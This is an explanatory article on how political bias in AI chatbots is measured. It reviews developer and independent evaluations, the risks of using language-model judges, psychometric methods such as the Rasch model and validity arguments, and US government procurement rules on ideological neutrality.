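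Free text removes the fixed answer options, but a model's ability still affects the score in another way. Suppose a model writes a good essay for a wealth tax and a poor one against it. The model may be capable of a better second essay than it wrote, or it may be able to produce fewer good arguments against the tax. The evidence may also be better on one side, in which case the model could make the essays equally convincing only by inventing something. All three causes produce a worse essay against the tax, but a developer would need to respond differently to each.

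### The developers' tests

OpenAI's test has about 500 questions on 100 topics from American politics and culture. Each topic has five versions of its question, ranging from liberal and emotionally charged, through neutral, to conservative and emotionally charged. The model GPT-5 Thinking grades the answers for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it with charged language, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without a good reason. The overall score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. At worst, the older models scored 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3), and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so comparing a model's score with theirs would be more informative than comparing it with zero.

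This score measures how much bias there is, but not which side it favours. The closest evidence of direction is OpenAI's finding that charged liberal questions made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did. The models may be more easily swayed by liberals, or the liberal questions may be more provocative. OpenAI's published examples on the border differ in more than their politics. The liberal one asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die, and the conservative one says the country is being invaded and proposes using the military.

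A weak model could also do well on this test by being bland. If it answers every question by saying that the issue is complex and people disagree, it dismisses nobody, offers no opinion and covers neither side more than the other. It loses marks only if the grader treats the answer as a refusal. Researchers can check whether the grader does this by running that one canned answer through it 500 times, just as they would score a random respondent on a questionnaire.

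OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, up to 1% of those could show signs of bias under the same estimate.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses paired prompts, which request the same kind of help from opposite political positions. One prompt might ask for a persuasive essay supporting a Democratic healthcare policy, and the other for an essay supporting a Republican one. Combining 150 American topics with nine types of task gives 1,350 pairs. According to Anthropic's technical description, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads both responses and chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful". A pair counts as even-handed if the model gives "similarly helpful" a probability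 above one half.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 Maverick on 66%. Anthropic ran Claude with its usual system prompt (standing instructions that the model sees before any conversation), which includes an instruction to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. This difference probably matters. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96%. Anthropic still tests for political bias before releases, and its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has a section on it.

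Llama's low score of 66% may not reflect slant, because inconsistent essay quality can also lower a model's score. Suppose two models have no slant, and the grader calls two essays similar when their quality differs by less than 1.5 points. (The numbers in this section's "suppose" examples are invented.) About 97% of pairs will count as even-handed for a model whose essay quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but only 71% will for a model with a standard deviation of 1 point.

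Counting which side got the better essay would separate the two explanations. If the better essays in Llama's roughly 460 uneven pairs split evenly between left and right, the model is erratic. Even a 55–45 split would be unlikely by chance if the pairs were independent, but nine pairs share each topic, so a cautious analyst would want a wider gap. Anthropic has published the prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can run this check.

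Anthropic also reports how often responses acknowledge opposing views. The grader marks each response from 1, for a clear and confident argument, to 5, for one so hedged that its position is hard to make out, and a mark of 4 or 5 counts as acknowledging opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, 46%. Anthropic treats a high rate as a sign that a model considers counterarguments, but someone who asked for a persuasive essay might find a hedged one half-hearted. A measure of slant should show whether one side's essays get more of the caveats, but Anthropic's rate hides this because it averages the two responses in each pair.

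### Two pictures of ChatGPT

Two outside tests in 2026 came to nearly opposite conclusions about OpenAI's models. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, written for *The Washington Post*, Schaul (2026) asked several models more than two dozen political questions, limited each answer to 30 words, and marked whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in a single answer. Google's model, which The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies as Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave both sides 93% of the time. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers even more often.

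The second test is a Swedish study led by Chalmers University of Technology, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, which the university publicised in October. It combined 107 policy proposals, most of them from voting-advice websites, with 77 writing tasks such as speeches, letters and social media captions. The tasks came from *IssueBench* (Röttger and colleagues, 2026), a collection of English prompts based on real users' requests. Each prompt had neutral, positive and negative versions, and six models wrote about 148,000 texts in response. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", or marked it as a refusal. On neutral prompts, OpenAI's model wrote mostly neutral or ambivalent text on 77 of the 107 issues. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 43.

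The country, the questions and probably the exact OpenAI model differed, but answer length may matter most. The Swedish study allowed about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), enough for several paragraphs. A model that would normally give one side and then the other has to drop something to fit into 30 words, and OpenAI's model may have dropped the right-leaning argument. That would still be a kind of slant, since it could have dropped the left-leaning one, and Gemini's answers show that both sides fit into 30 words. But the 80% figure comes from very short answers and may not hold for the longer ones that ChatGPT users usually get. OpenAI told the *Post* that it could not replicate the findings. Anyone could easily test the length explanation by asking the same questions with limits of 30, 100 and 300 words.

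The *Post* also asked every question five times and had an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, sort those answers. The model's labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the shares stayed fairly stable. These checks rule out careless coding and one-off answers as the main explanation, but they do little to reduce the uncertainty from using so few questions. With 30 questions, the margin of error around 80% would be about 14 points.

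### What counts as the middle

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) summarises the Swedish results for the public, with Grok as the exception. The underlying scores need some care to interpret.

The researchers placed each model on an issue by scoring its texts from +2 for "only pro" to −2 for "only con" and averaging the scores. On a proposal to introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts that were only pro, one mostly pro, 25 neutral, 17 mostly con and 20 only con, not counting three refusals. Its position was (22 + 1 − 17 − 40)/74, or −0.46, while the other models averaged +0.83. The researchers then measured how far each model was from each party, whose position was always −2, −1, +1 or +2, and averaged the distances over 97 issues. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but none of the differences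 between parties was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

A model that writes balanced text on every issue scores zero on all of them. Its distance from a party on each issue is then 1 if the party "agrees" or "disagrees" and 2 if it does so "completely", regardless of direction. Suppose one party answers mildly on 60 of the 97 issues and another on only 30, and both answer "completely" on the rest. The balanced model's average distance is 1.38 from the first party and 1.69 from the second, although it has not agreed with either on any issue. The closest party can therefore simply be the one that chose milder answers. This matters most for OpenAI's model, because so much of its text was neutral. Researchers should first calculate the distances for a respondent that scores zero on every issue, then report how far each model's distances differ from them.

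The neutral prompts also seem to have encouraged agreement. The study's example asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which is a request for one side. No model had a majority of "con" texts on any issue, and Grok had an "only pro" majority on 50 issues. Some of that support may come from the models following the prompt. The researchers rightly warn that "pro" means support for the proposal as written, not a left or right position.

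Nearly all of the 1,952 blank responses came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, almost always because it had run out of its token allowance. The study treated the blanks as missing data. Counting them as refusals would have raised DeepSeek's refusal rate from 2.9% to nearly 10%.

### Separating quality from stance

The first step is to give separate marks for qualities such as accuracy and relevance. A grader that only decides which of two essays is "better" has to weigh length, accuracy, relevance and strength of argument together, and different graders weigh them differently. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade some of the pairs Claude had graded, the two graders disagreed most over Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response was polite and neutral but never did what the user had asked, while Claude failed such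 pairs. A separate mark for relevance would have reduced this disagreement.

A program can measure length. To score accuracy, someone needs to check each factual claim, because invented statistics can make an essay more persuasive. To score strength of argument, researchers can ask supporters of each side of an issue to list their ten best arguments in advance, then count how many appear in the essay and rate how well it explains them. This gives the grader less say in what makes a good conservative or progressive argument. A separate grader should score stance without seeing the quality scores.

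Next, the researcher needs to know how big a gap to expect when politics isn't involved. Non-political pairs still have one side that wants a change and one that opposes it, such as essays for and against moving a chess club's meetings to Sundays. In the Swedish study, OpenAI's model argued against a proposal 98% of the time when asked to, but argued for one only 83% of the time when asked to. All six models showed some difference in this direction. If the left usually proposes the change in a test, the researcher could mistake this difference for reluctance to help the left.

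Suppose a model's left-wing essays average 7.4 out of 10 for strength of argument and its right-wing essays average 6.6. On non-political pairs, its essays for a change score 0.3 points higher than its essays against one. If the left-wing essay argues for the change in 80% of the political pairs and against it in the other 20%, the higher scores for pro-change essays explain 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.18 points of the gap. Something else must explain the other 0.62 points.

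The researcher can then ask for each side's best case, for instance as a brief for a debating team. Anthropic says that Claude should be able to make a case that supporters of each view would recognise as their own. If the averages become 8.0 and 7.8, the model can argue for the right about as well as for the left, but wasn't doing so by default. The scores should not be bunched near 10, because the upper limit of the scale would shrink any gap. The non-political pairs need the same instruction.

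If the gap remains, two further comparisons help to explain it:

| Test | If the model holds back by default | If it knows fewer arguments for one side | If the evidence favours one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for each side's best case | Gap mostly closes | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Also supply each side's best arguments and sources | Gap stays closed | Gap mostly closes | Gap remains |
| Have skilled advocates write both essays | No gap | No gap | Gap remains |

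Real results will be less clear-cut than the table. A model can know few arguments on a topic where the evidence is also lopsided. Some models may hold back even when asked for the best case for one side, which looks like ignorance. Asking the model to pick the stronger of two arguments for that side is a partial check, since this requires knowledge but doesn't require the model to make the case itself.

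An even score from a weak model is little evidence that the model is unbiased. If a small model writes the same three vague paragraphs whatever the topic, its left-wing and right-wing essays will be equally poor. This is another example of attenuation, and it is immediately visible in the quality marks.

### When the judge leans

148,000 essays are too many for people to read, so the judge is usually a language model, with its own abilities and possibly its own slant. It is often one of the models being tested or a related one. GPT-5 Thinking graded itself in OpenAI's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded itself in Anthropic's, and in the Swedish study one Gemini model sorted another's texts. This does not prove favouritism, and Anthropic's judge gave Gemini and Grok slightly higher scores than either Claude model.

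High agreement between judges is only limited evidence that their scores are accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs about whether a model had been even-handed, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. If two judges each called 90% of pairs even-handed at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55 for the two models, where 1 is perfect agreement. Judges can also agree because they share the same slant.

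Checking a judge against human labels is more useful if the check also measures the direction of the judge's errors. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, tested six possible judges on 500 human-labelled texts, half in English and half in Chinese, before using one to compare how models write about the United States and China. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels) of 0.81, and it did almost equally well in both languages. But an F1 score doesn't show whether a judge's errors favour one side. If a judge sorts 90% of balanced texts correctly and calls the other 10% left-leaning, a perfectly balanced model will appear to lean left by 10 points. The Swedish study also used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its planned check against 540 human-labelled texts was not yet complete when the paper appeared.

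The choice of method can also change how models rank. In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) scored five models for nationality bias in three ways. Llama 3.1 8B ranked last on BBQ, where it lost points for often answering that a question could not be answered. It ranked second when a larger Llama model judged its replies to loaded questions, probably because the same caution earned higher scores there.

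### The many-facet Rasch model

Exam boards have long had a similar problem with strict and lenient examiners. The many-facet Rasch model, which Mike Linacre developed in the 1980s, extends the item curve by adding a term for the judge:

log(Pₖ/Pₖ₋₁) = quality − task difficulty − judge severity − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the judge gives an essay grade k, Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the grade just below, and τₖ is how hard it is to move up from grade k−1 to grade k. If several judges mark overlapping sets of essays, the model can estimate each judge's severity and remove its effect from the essay scores.

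If the same judge marks both sides, strictness distorts a slant test only when the judge is stricter with one side. Psychometricians call this uneven strictness differential rater functioning, the equivalent for judges of differential item functioning (DIF), and they add a term to the equation for each combination of judge and group.

Suppose judges mark essays as "strong" or "not strong", so the left-hand side of the equation is the log-odds of "strong". Suppose also that task difficulty, general severity and τ are zero. Model A's essays have a quality of 1.0 for both sides. Model B's have 1.0 for the left and 0.4 for the right, so B is slanted. Judge 1 is fair, while Judge 2 subtracts 0.6 from the log-odds for every right-wing essay.

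| | Left-wing essays marked strong | Right-wing essays marked strong | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, Judge 1 | 73% | 73% | 0 |
| Model B, Judge 1 | 73% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Model A, Judge 2 | 73% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Model B, Judge 2 | 73% | 45% | 1.2 |

The two middle rows are identical, so a researcher who used only Judge 2 would get the same result for the even-handed model as a fair judge would give the slanted one.

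Using both judges shows that they differ by 0.6 and that the models differ by 0.6, but not which judge, if either, is fair. The table would be the same if Judge 2 were fair, Judge 1 favoured the right by 0.6, and the models' true slants were 0.6 and 1.2. Adding more judges doesn't settle it, because they could all lean the same way. The same problem arises when every test item is slanted, and solving it again requires evidence from outside the test.

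The outside measure could be a set of calibration essays, written by people, that a panel of readers from both sides has jointly rated as equally good. If Judge 1 marks 65% of both the left-wing and right-wing essays as strong, and Judge 2 marks 65% of the left-wing ones and 50% of the right-wing ones, Judge 2 favours left-wing essays by about 0.6 in log-odds, and the researcher can subtract that. With 100 essays per side, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.29, so several hundred would be safer. The panel needs to give left-wing and right-wing readers equal weight, since people tend to find their own side's essays more convincing.

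*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied this approach to nine recent models that rated social media comments for hate speech. Political essays may produce different results, but some of the findings are reason for caution. Of 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 showed a significant difference in how readily the model marked a comment as hateful. All nine models marked comments targeting Muslims as hateful more readily than expected from human ratings, and most did so less readily than expected for comments targeting gay people. Because human ratings served as the anchor, the differences could partly reflect the human raters' own leanings.

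Ratings also varied with the judge's capability. Across 33 models, more capable ones marked comments as hateful less readily (a correlation of 0.52 with a general capability index). When the researchers reversed the order of the ten questions about each comment, ratings shifted significantly for only the four least capable of the nine models. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of giving the next higher rating fell by nearly half.

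A judge that marks erratically also makes slanted models look fairer. If Judge 1 in the example had marked only half the essays properly and the rest at random, Model B's 73% and 60% would have become about 62% and 55%, roughly halving the gap. A developer can therefore get a better result from an unreliable judge without anybody intending it. Researchers should mark some essays twice, swapping the order of the two sides the second time, and publish how often the judge's verdict changed.

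## Judging a published claim that a model leans

People who read that a chatbot leans left usually see a score and a headline, but seldom the answers behind them. Teachers and employers who receive test scores are in a similar position, and the testing profession has written rules for them. The best known are in *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint work of three American associations, for education researchers (AERA), psychologists (APA) and measurement specialists (NCME). The 2014 edition still appears to be the latest, and AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) lists the committee revising it. In *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, respondents wanted the new edition to address AI and machine learning.

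### From answers to a conclusion

The central rule is that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted for a particular use, not of the test itself. Slides from the National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS, 2015) trace this emphasis to the 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. "The Political Compass Test is invalid" is therefore an incomplete criticism. The test may be good enough to show that chatbots as a group give left-leaning answers to it, but still be useless for ranking two developers.

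The 2014 edition also has a chapter on fairness. AERA's *Standards for Education and Psychological Testing*, a briefing on that edition, lists among the chapter's themes finding and removing irrelevant sources of performance. In a slant test, reading ability is an irrelevant source. (In a reading test, slant would be.)

The psychometrician Michael Kane turned the rule about interpretations into a procedure, starting with a paper in 1992. Whoever makes a claim writes down every inference between the answers and the conclusion, then gives evidence for each. Take the claim that developer A's models lean further left than developer B's, so a government should buy from B. It needs at least five inferences:

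1. Scoring: the program or judge recorded the answers correctly, and equally well for both sides.
2. Generalisation: other statements, wordings and runs would give about the same score.
3. Explanation: the score differs because of slant, and not because of ability or answering habits.
4. Extrapolation: the models also lean this way in the work that officials would give them.
5. Decision: a lean of this size is a good enough reason to choose B, given what else the government needs.

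Evidence for one inference does not support the others. A hundred thousand more answers would strengthen the second inference but not the third. Ye and colleagues consider studies that only administer a scale and report the score to be of limited scientific value. Kane's procedure shows why, since such studies have evidence for only part of the first inference and readers have to assume the rest.

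### Eight questions for a reader

The questions below turn these inferences into checks that a reader can make on a published study.

| | Question | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which models, topics and uses does the claim cover? | The test covered a narrower set |
| 2 | Where do random, constant and blank answers land? | The model scores no further out than they do |
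| 3 | Does the lean survive reversed statements and reversed answer options? | It disappears or changes sides |
| 4 | Could the models do the task, and were they equally able? | The models near the centre fail a comprehension test, or the gap closes among equally able models |
| 5 | Did the scoring lose or misjudge answers? | Filling the gaps with one side's answers changes the conclusion, or the judge's errors favour one side by as much as the lean |
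| 6 | Do the wording, language, questionnaire or asker matter? | Changing them changes the side or the ranking |
| 7 | Does the result rest on a few items or a few related models? | The gap closes without the flagged items, or could be chance once relatives count as one model |
| 8 | Do the models lean in the work the claim is about? | They don't, or nobody checked |

A claim only has to pass the checks that are relevant to it. The fourth question doesn't matter for a claim about what users receive, but it matters a great deal for the claim by Exler and colleagues that bias grows with model size. If a claim fails a relevant check, the study hasn't shown whether the model leans or is neutral.

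### A careful study under the same questions

The study by Faulborn and colleagues is one of the more careful in the field, so it is a fair test of the list. Unlike most studies, it defines political bias before measuring it. Political scientists usually describe an ideology as a set of stable ideas that depend on one another. From this, the researchers infer that a model that argues for both sides has no position to measure, and they don't count it as biased. They also score economic and cultural issues separately.

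The study tested 11 models on 89 statements, each with a paraphrase and a political opposite. Each version was presented with ten different introductions in each of three runs, for a total of 88,110 answers. Random answers and constant agreement both score zero on average, so the study passes on the second question. It also mostly passes on the third, at least for reversed statements, although some of the opposites are not exact.

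But the definition is stricter than the score. Suppose one model takes the left-wing side on 30 of 100 pairs of opposite statements and contradicts itself on the other 70, while another takes the left-wing side on 65 and the right-wing side on 35. Both score −0.30, but by the researchers' definition the first has hardly any ideology. Publishing the share of contradictory pairs beside each score would let readers distinguish the two models.

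The models trained to follow instructions hold up well when the prompt's wording changes, since no introduction moved them to the right-wing side overall. The base models are much less reliable. For example, the base version of Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-wing when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when the prompt said "please respond". The researchers also had Llama 3.1 405B rewrite the statements, and they call the resulting differences negligible. Most models' scores moved by less than 0.1 on the scale from −1 to 1, but the tuned Falcon 7B moved by 0.15, which is not negligible when the most biased models score only about halfway to the end of the scale.

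The scoring is the weaker part. A classifier labelled the free-text answers, and the researchers discarded any label in which it had less than 90% confidence. The remaining labels agreed well with human labels (F1 score of 0.93), but the rule removed about a third of the data. If a model lost a third of its answers and scored −0.30 on the rest, its score on all its answers could be anywhere from −0.53 to +0.13. The tuned models probably lost much less than a third, since the discarded answers were concentrated among the base models.

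#### Does the Political Compass exaggerate?

The researchers took some of their statements from the World Values Survey because social scientists have documented and tested it for decades. The Political Compass has little documentation and includes items with no obvious political content, such as one on whether astrology explains things accurately. GPT-3.5 leaned further left on the Political Compass than on the survey items, and so did the tuned Mistral model on cultural issues. GPT-4 and the larger Falcon model scored about the same on both.

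The two sets of items also ranked the 11 models somewhat differently, with rank correlations of 0.60 on cultural issues and 0.71 on economic ones. If there were no ties, 11 of the 55 pairs of models changed order on cultural issues and eight did on economic ones. This is decent evidence that the choice of questionnaire matters.

"Exaggerates" is a stronger claim, because it holds only if the survey items give the right answer. They may just cover different topics. There are also only 27 of them, if all 62 Political Compass statements are among the 89. If a model's scores on single statements have a standard deviation of 0.6, the difference between its averages on the two sets has a margin of error of about ±0.27 from the choice of statements alone. The published intervals come from resampling the data 10,000 times, and they leave this uncertainty out if the resampling drew single answers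 instead of whole statements.

#### Does anything rule out an ability effect?

The study reports that instruction tuning moves models significantly to the left, but its comparison of base and tuned models does not separate bias from capability. The base models gave worse answers, had much wider margins of error and changed sides depending on the introduction, as models would if they often failed to do the task. Attenuation from those failures could explain why they scored near zero. The researchers acknowledge that prompting may be a poor way to test base models, but they had no measure of ability to check this.

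For the comparison among tuned models, there is some indirect evidence against a large ability effect. The 40-billion-parameter Falcon model scored close to the 7-billion one. GPT-4 was the most capable model in the study and leaned much less than GPT-3.5, the reverse of what attenuation predicts. (Neutral answers also pull this score towards zero, so GPT-4 may have declined to take sides more often.)

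The study supports the claim that these tuned models gave left-leaning answers to these statements, and does so better than most earlier work. It doesn't show that tuning changed the models' slant. It also doesn't describe current systems, since it used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5.

### What a study should publish

The study could have checked comprehension by asking each of the 11 models once what each of the 89 statements proposes. This would have added only 979 questions, about 1% of the total. Any study that compares models should report ability scores like these and name the ability they measure.

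The most useful thing to publish is a table of every answer, with the exact prompt, the model's raw text and the label it received in each row. Other people can then find mistakes that don't show in a summary, as they can with Braun's published counts. Refusals, neutral answers and unreadable answers each need their own label, because readers can't calculate how far the missing answers could move the score if all three are grouped as "other".

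A model's name does not identify exactly what was tested, because companies update the model behind the name. A study should also give the dated version, the date of testing, the system prompt and the temperature. Faulborn and colleagues give dated versions for the OpenAI models and say that their code, data and prompts are available, which is more than many studies offer.

A study that compares models should report both the raw gap between them and the gap after adjusting for ability. If it reports only one, readers can't tell whether the other would have changed the conclusion.

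Once test items are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and future scores will look better than they should. Exam boards deal with this by retiring questions after use. Designers of a slant test could publish half the items and leave the other half with an outside auditor, who would report whether scores on the two halves agree. Secrecy on the developers' side is harder to deal with. The publisher's summary of the 2014 *Standards for educational and psychological testing* already noted a tension between proprietary algorithms and test users' need to evaluate them.

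### When a score decides a purchase

The US government now has rules on political slant in the language models it buys, starting with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. The order requires agencies to buy only models developed in line with two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that models give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and that developers don't intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a vendor breaks its contract and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can charge it for the cost of removing the model.

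The order requires little measurement. Vendors can meet its demand for openness about ideological judgements by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. The budget office's December guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to request four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, user guides and a way for users to report bad outputs. Agencies that want more assurance may also request items from a second list, which includes the results of bias tests such as paired political prompts. Neither the order nor the guidance sets a passing score or requires vendors to account for a model's ability when they report bias.

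Some agencies ask for more. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to its contracting officers, contains a clause that requires contractors to test for systematic bias, including with prompt pairs "where feasible", check compliance again every year, and provide summary results on request. The executive order forbids developers to encode partisan judgements intentionally, and no slant score can show intent. The department's clause instead forbids a model to systematically favour any party or viewpoint by default, whatever the reason, and a good test could provide evidence about whether a model does so.

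The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies use, first tightened its requirements and then relaxed them. Its March 2026 draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply with the two principles, and its June draft dropped that qualifier, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The final version, which took effect on October 19, removed the ban on embedding partisan judgements and instead requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government may still run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially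 increases biased output.

The order remains in force. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on October 20 the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them template contract language. The budget office's guidance expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it.

An agency that relied on a raw slant score under these rules could buy the wrong model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it rejects any model that leans more than 11 points. Model X understands half the test items and leans 10 points, while Model Y understands 90% and leans 12. X passes and Y fails, yet with full understanding X would lean 20 points and Y about 13. If the vendor later improves X until it also understands 90% of the items, its lean will rise to 18 points. The vendor might then have to report an increase in bias, even though the model is no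 more partisan than before.

#### The arguments over the rules

The administration argues that ideological agendas make models less accurate, and that the government shouldn't pay for inaccurate models even if it is hesitant to regulate what companies sell to everyone else. The order's examples include a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, and one that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for other races. The second example is in effect a paired-prompt test, and refusing only one side is good evidence of different treatment. But both examples involve images, and the order covers language models, whose political slant is usually harder to see.

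Critics disagree about whether the rules demand too much or too little, and contractors mostly say too much. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that an industry coalition said companies that only resell or host a model generally cannot guarantee its neutrality. Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything another company's model does.

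Others worry about who decides what is ideological. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who considers the neutrality requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias, but objects that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks officials could still use the final GSA wording to put political pressure on vendors, though less easily than the earlier drafts.

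Hickok (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the budget office's guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a serious weakness because a vendor can choose a test on which its model looks neutral, and a summary of the results won't show whether the model was guessing. Agencies could fix part of this without new rules. Vought's second list already includes accuracy scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions, so an agency can ask for evidence that a model could answer the questions correctly as well as that it didn't lean.
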